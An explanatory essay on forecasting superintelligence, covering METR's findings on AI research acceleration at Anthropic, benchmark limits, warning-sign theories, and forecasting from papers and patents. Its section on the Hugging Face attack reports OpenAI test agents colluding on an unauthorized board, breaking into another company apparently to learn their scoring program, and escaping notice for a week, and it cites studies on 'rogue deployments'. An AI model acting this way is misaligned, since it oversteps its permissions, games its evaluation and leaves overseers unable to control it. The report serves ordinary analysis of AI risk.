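METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

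Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement more than they should have to.

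The most dramatic but weakest evidence comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey by the company for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. If researchers were 12 times as productive and nothing else held them up, the company's rate of progress should have much more than doubled. Either the employees overestimated the benefit, or other parts of the work, such as running experiments, sped up much less.

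The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have another explanation for the acceleration. In their analysis, which Naam cites, higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Both could be partly right, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Doubling the pace of research would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, which requires AI systems to get better at research faster than the research gets harder. If AI doubles the speed of research but each new advance takes twice as much work as the one before, the next advance takes as long as the last. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the assessment and were not confident in the result.

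### What the tests leave out

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new line of research. Tests favour checkable answers for much the same reason, so they tend to cover the skills that training has improved most. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up from 2024 on several measures, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work with less checkable answers.

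METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. This is a small sample, but the two tasks resemble the parts of research that people at AI companies still do themselves.

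Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His estimates from test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times people with general skills, while a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, the messiness of real work would account for the remaining three- to fourfold gap. The gap matters less if it closes quickly, and 33-fold is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, and if he is right, the gap is widening.

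AI ability has become uneven, even in the newest models. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it solves extremely hard problems but complained that it often fails to work out what the user wants. Even if Brown is right, the model is still far from meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all" domains, including social skills and general wisdom. No existing test covers anything like that range.

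### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

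The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them that day.

Risk researchers would call this a possible precursor, a smaller event that shares some of its causes with the disaster they fear. It fits part of the argument about loss of control because the agents pursued a goal their overseers had not intended, on a large scale, and the overseers did not know for about a week. That spring, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its study of four AI companies had found that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

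But OpenAI regained control, and the damage was not permanent and fell far short of a global catastrophe. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the attack would probably count as a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees. The agents were also in a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been during an unrelated task. The attack is evidence that AI systems well short of superintelligence can get outside their limits, but it is very weak evidence about whether people could stop a system much more capable than humans.

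Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？*, published in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that the year's hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They think the phrase "runaway model" misdescribes the incidents and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why 700 of them attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

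### Would people recognize a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI would persuade everyone to act. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people often hold back because they're afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. He expected nothing similar for AGI, partly because even leading experts have been bad at predicting breakthroughs in their own field shortly before they happened. Wilbur Wright,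 for example, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it in 1903.

The events of 2026 partly fit his prediction. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that after METR's report on Anthropic, the forecaster Eli Lifland said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Two weeks later Naam, who had read the same findings, argued that the charts pointing to imminent superintelligence were wrong. Experts were surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

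Yudkowsky was less right about embarrassment, because people can now say in public that AI is moving dangerously fast without looking foolish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. But people who agree that there are signs of danger can still disagree about whether to stop, and so far most of the companies have carried on.

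Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone were more hopeful about warnings. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021) they proposed a way to choose warning signs in advance, which they called canaries after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. Researchers start with an outcome, such as AI that can do most economically valuable work, and ask experts which abilities today's systems would need to get there. The experts then draw a map together, with an arrow from each ability to any others it would help bring about. An ability with many arrows from it is a canary, because progress on it would probably lead to progress on many others.

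One ability on their illustrative map was flexible memory. A system that could store what it learned and use it later might be able to take on long projects, learn a job by doing it and recover from its mistakes. If engineers solved memory, people would have reason to expect those other abilities soon afterwards.

The canary method has held up in one respect. Skill at AI research would lead to progress in almost every other ability, and it has become the ability that AI companies and METR watch most closely. Anthropic's early-warning threshold works much like a canary. But METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's July models had crossed it, so choosing a warning sign in advance does not guarantee that people will agree on when it has appeared.

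Speed is a harder problem. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, which would leave a government very little time to pass a law. The order in which AI gains abilities is also hard to predict. Models have learned to do very hard mathematics without learning to judge what a user wants, and a forecast based on human abilities could easily have predicted the opposite order. Still, canaries, or early warning signs, seem more useful than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, but mainly if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to them.

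### Is superintelligence near?

El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, thinks nothing observed so far supports the idea. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he argues that sixty years after Good's paper nobody had seen a machine keep improving itself, and that people had devised every major advance in how AI systems are built. He classes superintelligence as a speculative risk and says the long absence of evidence should make people more sceptical.

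El Louadi's claim about human ideas still mostly holds, judging by what OpenAI's staff have said. His claim about diminishing returns is weaker. He points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. His data also end in autumn 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. And for most of those sixty years no machine was close to being able to do AI research, so the lack of self-improvement then is little evidence of what will happen once one can.

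Yann LeCun calls large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and GPT, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The trouble models have had with coffee and computer screens lends this some support. But even if he is right, superintelligence could arrive sooner than he expects if language models become good enough at research to help people find a better method. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, disputed that GPT-6 Astra is even AGI.

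Other researchers think there may be little time. In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and more than a dozen colleagues discussed tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported their warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's systems, and Pachocki works at a company that builds them, so they know the technology well. But the extrapolations depend on progress on checkable tasks carrying over to the rest of research, which Naam doubts.

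Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and added, "We also might not." This forecast is vague, but the evidence does not support a much more precise one. A superintelligent AI researcher would not necessarily be a full superintelligence, although it might soon help to build one.

### When would "not yet available" stop being true?

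The definition of superintelligence suggests a test. An outside body would choose a wide range of fields in advance, including some without checkable answers, such as negotiating, managing people and choosing research questions. It would set new tasks in each field for one AI system and the best people available, and judges would grade the work without knowing whose it was. If the system won clearly in nearly every field, it would be hard to deny that superintelligence existed. The system would have to win without a harness specially designed for each field, and be at least as reliable as the professionals it beat.

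Earlier signs would come from AI research. One would be METR's staff using tests designed by a model because those tests were better than the staff's own. Another would be researchers at an AI company crediting AI with most of the key ideas behind a new model. The strongest sign would be a system that chose its own research questions, ran the experiments and trained a more capable successor without anyone stepping in to correct it, followed by the successor doing the same thing faster. That would be the process Good described, though not yet superintelligence.

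The public might not hear about any of these signs straight away. Anthropic finished training several of the models in METR's assessment between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR published its findings in November. Anyone relying on published papers and patents would probably learn of a superintelligence later still. For some time, only the company that built it might have access to it.

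## How can research papers and patents warn of a technology before it exists?

A new technology usually leaves a public trail before anyone can buy it. Scientists publish a discovery, engineers publish attempts to use it, companies apply for patents, and products come last. Indexes of scientific journals cover basic research, engineering indexes cover applied research, patent databases cover development, and newspapers cover what is on sale. Analysts who forecast technology watch the early stages, because a surge of papers on a subject with few patents and no products may give them several years' warning. Superintelligence might leave a similar trail if its developers kept publishing.

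Basic research tends to come before a new technology, but not always. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) gives several cases where engineers made progress without new science. Aircraft makers in the 1930s replaced dome-headed rivets with flush ones, which made planes much more aerodynamic but required no major discovery. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and smartphones mostly combined parts that already existed. An analyst waiting for a burst of basic research would have missed all of these.

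### From a search term to a trend

The work starts with choosing search terms, and a poor choice undermines the later analysis. Someone studying fuel cells who searches only for "fuel cell" will miss papers that use an abbreviation such as PEMFC, while a search for "cell" would bring in much of biology. A technology without a settled name is even harder to search for. Nobody in 1938 would have known to search physics journals for "fission", because physicists borrowed the word from biology only in 1939.

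The analyst then collects the papers and patents and removes duplicates. One piece of research may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. One invention may appear in the patent records of several countries, so analysts count patent families, which are sets of applications and patents that cover the same invention. If a company files for a patent on the same battery in the United States, Japan and Germany, the three filings count as one family.

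Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so a chart of patents by filing year nearly always drops at the end, even if the field is growing fast. The analyst has to leave out the last year and a half or estimate what is missing. Some applications stay hidden longer. In the United States, an applicant who doesn't plan to file abroad can ask the office not to publish unless it grants the patent, and governments can order that an application be kept secret.

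Growth in the number of papers on a subject means little unless it is compared with the growth of science as a whole. Rotolo and colleagues found that papers with "emerging technologies" or a similar phrase in the title increased by an average of 12.5% a year between 1980 and 2013. But the database they searched itself grew by 4.9% a year, so these papers' share of it rose by about 7% a year.

Two papers that cite many of the same earlier works probably deal with the same problem, and so do two papers that later authors often cite together. A paper's references are available the day it comes out, while later citations take years to build up, so shared references give the earlier warning. Software groups papers by these citation links, or by words that tend to occur together, and analysts look for a dense cluster that was not there a few years before. Experts still have to judge whether the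 cluster describes a new technology or an old one under a new name.

### What makes a technology "emerging"?

Rotolo and colleagues complain that many studies measure the emergence of technologies without defining it. They compared 12 earlier definitions and identified five attributes. An emerging technology is radically new, at least in the field where people are starting to use it. It grows fast relative to other technologies in that field. It is coherent, meaning that a lasting community of researchers works on something recognizably separate from its parent technologies. It could have a prominent impact. Finally, it is uncertain and ambiguous, because most of the impact lies in the future and people disagree about what the technology is for.

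Wireless communication shows that a technology's novelty depends on the field. It began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. People later used it to reach lighthouses that had no telegraph wire, then to broadcast speech, then for Wi-Fi. It was radically new in each field even though the underlying technology was old, so a search for new discoveries in physics would have found only the laboratory equipment.

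Only three of the 12 definitions mention growth, while nine mention impact. But growth is much easier to count, and no count of papers can show how much a technology will eventually matter. Growth also comes late, so counting papers is least informative when a warning would be most useful. In what Rotolo and colleagues call "pre-emergence", a technology is at its most novel, but the people working on it are scattered and the number of papers is rising slowly or not at all. Some technologies at this stage never emerge.

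### One set of counts, two dates

To estimate a date from counts of papers and patents, the analyst fits a growth curve. The curve is usually S-shaped, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the field matures. But the early part of the curve gives very little information about where it will level off.

Suppose a field produced 20 papers in 2021 and has grown by about 25% a year since. An S-curve that fits this is:

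N = K / (1 + (K/20 − 1) × 1.25⁻ᵗ)

Here *N* is the number of papers a year, *t* is the number of years since 2021, and *K* is the ceiling, the most papers the field will ever produce in a year. One analyst thinks the field is a narrow speciality and sets the ceiling at 1,000, while another thinks it will become a major industry and sets it at 100,000.

| Year | Papers counted | Curve with ceiling of 1,000 | Curve with ceiling of 100,000 |
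|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2022 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2023 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2024 | 39 | 38 | 39 |
| 2025 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| 2026 | 60 | 59 | 61 |
| 2031 | – | 160 | 186 |
| 2041 | – | 639 | 1,705 |

After rounding, both curves match every count to within one paper. But if both analysts expect the first products when the field reaches half its ceiling, the first will predict 2038 and the second 2059. Counting the same six years more carefully can't show which forecast is right, because a field at 6% of a low ceiling grows almost identically to one at 0.06% of a high ceiling. Five more years of counts would help a little, since by 2031 the curves differ by 26 papers, about twice the random variation expected in counts of that size.

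So the ceiling has to come from somewhere else, such as an older technology that seems similar. Daim, Rueda and colleagues (2006), in *Forecasting emerging technologies*, combined counts of papers and patents with growth curves, analogies and scenarios to make forecasts for fuel cells, food safety and optical storage. A date based on an analogy is only as reliable as the analogy. It also depends on the rule that products arrive at the halfway point, which I made up for this example and which no set of early counts could confirm.

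### How accurate are the forecasts?

American intelligence agencies have tried to automate this work. In September 2011 their research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), launched the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme, according to the official announcement reprinted by Smart Data Collective (2011). Its software was meant to read scientific papers and patents continuously, in several languages, and nominate technical areas for analysts to examine, with evidence for each choice. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* explains that the existing approach took experts a great deal of time, and that hardly anyone had systematically checked its results against later events.

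IARPA also funded SciCast, a forecasting project in which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part, with over 700 questions about science and technology. IARPA reports that SciCast beat its accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". That figure is a best case, and it measures how well people forecast, so it is not evidence that software can spot a new technology from papers and patents. *An indicator of technical emergence* describes a script, produced by the FUSE research, that calculates a family of emergence scores for a chosen topic. These scores can rank topics, but they don't give the probability that a topic will lead to a working technology.

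A proper test would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 research topics will lead to an important technology, and an indicator picks out 9 of those 10 but also 5% of the other 990. That 5% is about 50 topics, so the analyst gets a list of about 59, and each topic on it has about a 15% chance of being important.

### What a patent does not prove

A patent is weaker evidence of a working technology than it looks. An applicant has to explain how to make and use the invention, but usually doesn't need to have made it. American patents may include "prophetic examples", which describe experiments nobody has performed and predict their results. By convention, applicants write these in the present or future tense and use the past tense only for work that has been done. Software that counts keywords won't distinguish "the mixture was heated to 80°C", which should report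 an actual experiment, from "the mixture is heated to 80°C", which may be only a plan.

A patent doesn't show that anyone intends to build the technology, since some companies file patents to block rivals. Others keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them, so a lack of patents is poor evidence that nobody is developing the technology.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in June 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. He had realized that if an atom hit by one neutron released two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would grow. But he didn't know of any element that behaved this way, and the reactions he described relied partly on particles whose existence nobody had demonstrated.

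Szilard also persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. It did not become public until 1949. Even if it had been public in 1936, a sensible reader could have dismissed it, because leading British physicists thought Szilard's scheme was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

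### The fission papers of 1939

Published papers gave a much better warning. On 6 January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed fission. Whether fission could lead to a reactor or a bomb depended on how many neutrons each splitting atom released, since some would always escape or be absorbed without splitting another atom. In March, a team in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons. On 22 April, the team published an estimate of three to four per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough.

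Governments heard about the April paper almost at once. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, a little over six years after the paper.

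The warning came from one number in one paper, not from counting papers. The literature on fission was less than four months old, far too young for a growth curve. People who understood the number still disagreed about what it meant. Joliot, Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon, if ever. They were imagining a bomb that used tons of natural uranium, and had not seriously considered separating out enough of the rare isotope uranium-235.

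Szilard, by then in New York, had tried to stop the April paper from appearing. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but ask the journals to delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed. Joliot's team refused in the first week of April, partly because they believed, wrongly, that an American laboratory had already given the crucial result to the press. The Columbia University physicists then published too.

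### When the papers stopped

Szilard had failed to stop physicists from publishing on fission, but after war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain held back their work. Americans went on publishing. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors to suggest that a committee check papers on fission before publication. Weart dates this to around the beginning of June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, puts Breit's original proposal in April. Within weeks of starting, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

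The physicists withheld some of their most useful results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out that a reactor should produce what turned out to be plutonium, and he agreed to delay his paper. According to APS News (2024), papers withheld during the war came out in 1946. Anyone who uses this case to test a forecasting method has to date those papers by when outsiders could read them, not by when they were written.

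Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that there must be a secret project, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research. Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have been decisive. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, which was much stronger evidence than the absence of published papers.

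Papers on a subject may also stop appearing because the idea failed, its funding ended, or researchers started calling it something else. Failure was an unlikely explanation for the silence on fission, which had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics. A better explanation was that physicists had moved to other war work, as most Soviet nuclear physicists did in 1941, halting their research. The silence also extended well beyond fission. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish.

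The timing supported Flyorov's reading, because American papers on fission had stopped appearing in the middle of 1940, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war. But he could draw that conclusion only because he knew the subject well enough to expect more papers. An analyst who only fitted a growth curve to the American papers would have seen what looked like a field that grew rapidly in 1939 and ended in 1940.

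## What do AI papers, patents and projects show about superintelligence?

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. Over these periods, papers grew by about 9% a year and patents by about 29%. These records give analysts plenty of data for forecasting technology, but most of them concern much more ordinary things than superintelligence.

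### What the counts include

Totals differ widely because organizations count different things. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, published new figures in July 2026. Its *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

| Who counts | What counts as one | Latest total | China's share |
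|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | An English-language AI paper in computer science | About 258,000 (2024) | 17.8% |
| Stanford HAI | A granted AI patent | 131,121 (2024) | 74.2% |
| WIPO | A published family of AI patents or applications | Over 435,000 (2025) | – |
| WIPO | A published family on generative AI | 37,808 (2025) | About three quarters |

WIPO's patent total for all AI is more than three times Stanford HAI's. WIPO's figure covers a later year and includes applications that have not been granted, some of which never will be.

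The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, combines records of papers, patents and private investment. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes the tracker's paper counts for 2016 to 2024. The counts include preprints and working papers but leave out any article without an English title or abstract, such as one written entirely in Chinese.

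Country shares of AI papers are uncertain because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the papers from 2024. It ranks China first, followed by Europe with 11.1% of papers, India with 7.6% and the United States with 7.3%. Leaving out the unassigned papers raises China's share to about 29%. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year that the unassigned share jumped, so missing country data may explain some of the fall.

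China's lead in patents also needs careful interpretation. American patents make up only 12% of AI patent grants but receive about 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents. Chinese applicants mostly file in China. Worldwide, only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 covered more than one jurisdiction. Filing in more than one costs more and suggests that the applicant expects to make money from the invention.

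One company can distort a country's patent trend. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, faster than those of any other leading country. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, accounted for nearly 3,000 of them and had filed virtually all of its applications in 2023. A growth curve fitted to the Japanese figures would mostly reflect SoftBank's decision to file so many patents.

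The counts are also old by the time they are published. The newest paper and patent figures in Stanford HAI's April 2026 report are from 2024, so they don't cover the speedup in AI research that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026.

### What the papers and patents are about

Stanford HAI sorts papers into ten leading topics, from machine learning (about 196,000 papers in 2024) to robotics (about 5,000). A paper can belong to several topics. None of the ten is AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

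Keywords for those subjects would be easy to count, but the count would be hard to interpret, because philosophers can write a great deal about superintelligence without bringing it any closer. A paper about using AI to speed up the software that trains AI might never mention recursive self-improvement, yet be much more relevant to it than a paper with the phrase in its title.

Typical AI patents are practical and narrow. One of Stanford HAI's examples, a Chinese patent from 2022, claims a method for predicting how much computing power each service in a data centre will need. An American patent from the same year covers software that forecasts natural hazards and maps the infrastructure they threaten. Another describes a headset that uses machine learning to fill in parts of a scene its cameras can't see. Even a hundred thousand more patents like these would only be evidence that companies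 find AI useful.

### Projects that aim at AGI

A more direct approach is to look for people who say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has published two surveys of such projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first such list, with 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 in 37 countries. It defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which is a lower bar than matching a skilled human at most intellectual work.

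Nearly all of the 60% increase in the number of projects counted between the 2017 and 2020 surveys came from better searching. For both surveys, the researchers went through the field's main journal and conference proceedings and ran keyword searches. In 2020 they added a database of companies, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. When Fitzgerald and colleagues used the wider search to look again at 2017, they found 70 projects instead of 45. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 new ones had appeared, so the real increase was from 70 to 72. They concluded that the field had changed little.

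They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI described GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT later developed. Their entry on OpenAI covers its funding, goals and attitude to safety, but does not mention language models. They also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's systems, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. They explained that deep learning projects would otherwise have dominated the results. They judged Google Brain, where several of the people who designed the basis of modern language models had worked, "not sufficiently focused on AGI".

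This was a reasonable way to keep the survey manageable, and it identified some of the right organizations. The four largest projects were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. A reader in 2020 would have learned a fair amount from the survey about who might build AGI, but very little about how they might do it.

Projects' claims about themselves were much less useful. One small company said it had already built "a true AGI". Pei Wang, who leads a project at Temple University, suggested in 2011 that his system might reach human level by 2021. Another company, ORBAI, filed a patent in 2019 for NeuroCAD, a tool it intended to use to create AGI by 2025. No company had produced a recognized AGI by the end of that year. The researchers also made a separate list of the many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

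Fitzgerald and colleagues treated 72 projects as a minimum because their survey relied on public information and mostly on searches in English. They found nine projects with military connections, mostly for basic research. They found no large government effort to build AGI for strategic advantage, though a secret programme would be the hardest kind to find from public information.

The 2020 survey seems to be the latest of its kind. In *Who's Involved?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a shorter and more recent list of only those companies that have said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. It includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Anthropic did not exist when Fitzgerald and colleagues did their search.

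### Would papers and patents have predicted today's systems?

The systems of 2023 to 2026 are a fair test, because most of them are based on one published design. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer in a paper on machine translation. Earlier translation systems typically processed a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so engineers could train much larger models on much more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use versions of the design.

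At the end of 2017, an analyst would have had almost no chance of spotting the importance of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. It was one of more than 100,000 AI papers that year, and its main results were better translations from English into German and French. Google's patent on the design, granted in 2019, claims a system that turns one sequence into another using layers that weigh each item in the input against the others. A reader of that claim would have no reason to expect a machine that writes software. In October 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published another new design, capsule networks, which also led to many follow-up papers but never became nearly as important.

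Two years later the method would have worked better. By then researchers had built a series of language models from transformers, and their papers cited one another heavily. Software that looks for new clusters of papers would probably have found this cluster and shown that computers were getting better at language. It would not have shown how much better they would become, or that models trained to predict text would later solve research-level mathematics.

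As with fission, the most useful warning came from a measurement. In January 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI reported how a language model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more computing power to train it. Over a very wide range, the relationship was roughly:

error ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Here *C* is the total computing used in training. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The trend had shown no sign of levelling off. A company that could pay for a bigger model therefore had good reason to expect a better one, and GPT-3 followed in May.

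A careful reader could therefore have predicted in 2020 that companies would build much larger language models and that these would predict text more accurately. But the reader could not have worked out from the formula what a model with 11% less error would be able to do. Physicists in 1940 could use measurements of neutrons to get a rough idea of an explosion, whereas nobody in 2020 had a theory for predicting a model's skill at mathematics or hacking from its errors in predicting text.

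Patents were a much worse predictor. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, WIPO counted 881 new patent families on large language models and 2,370 on generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network produces images or other data and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples. An analyst relying on these counts would have picked the wrong technology. By 2025, new families on language models had risen to more than 14,100, compared with 5,245 for the older method.

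The 18-month delay before publication explains part of this. Applications published in 2023 were mostly filed in 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But WIPO also attributes the later surge to ChatGPT and the commercial interest that followed. Most of the patents came after the product, while forecasters rely on patents coming first.

### What companies keep to themselves

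The next test would be harder, because the companies building the strongest systems now disclose less about them. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, using a list from Epoch AI. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as did not.

Companies have also become less prominent in the most influential AI research. Industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only 6 in 2024. The real decline is probably smaller, because joint papers with universities are counted separately. Google contributed to 7 of the top 100 in 2024, more than the total for industry alone.

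A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a larger model has more of them. The highest reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the figure for several of their largest models, so the plateau may not mean that models have stopped growing. The amount of computing used for training, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

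Georgy Flyorov took the silence of American physicists as a sign of a secret bomb project. AI companies' silence about their methods would be weaker evidence of a secret project. The companies openly say they are trying to build very powerful systems, and commercial rivalry is enough to explain why they don't tell competitors how.

Patents are an especially poor guide to which company is most likely to build a superintelligence. SoftBank has the most generative AI patent families, with 2,985, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has 1,083. As of late 2025, OpenAI had 35 patent filings, mostly for product features such as image generation and text editing. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and moving quickly.

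Even complete patent records would leave out much of what made recent models better, because a company can buy more chips without a new patent. GPT-4's basic design, the transformer, had been public since 2017. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took on the order of a million times as much computing as training the original transformer, along with a vastly larger collection of text. Much of the improvement came from money, chips, data and the practical knowledge needed to make them work together.

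### Changing words and automated authors

Keyword counts can reflect fashion as well as research. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes how AGI, once a fringe idea, now appears in companies' research plans and marketing. If more papers mention AGI, researchers may therefore be doing new work or giving old work a more exciting name. The count would also miss people who avoid the term. According to Aguirre, Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes it, although his company is among the most likely to build such a system.

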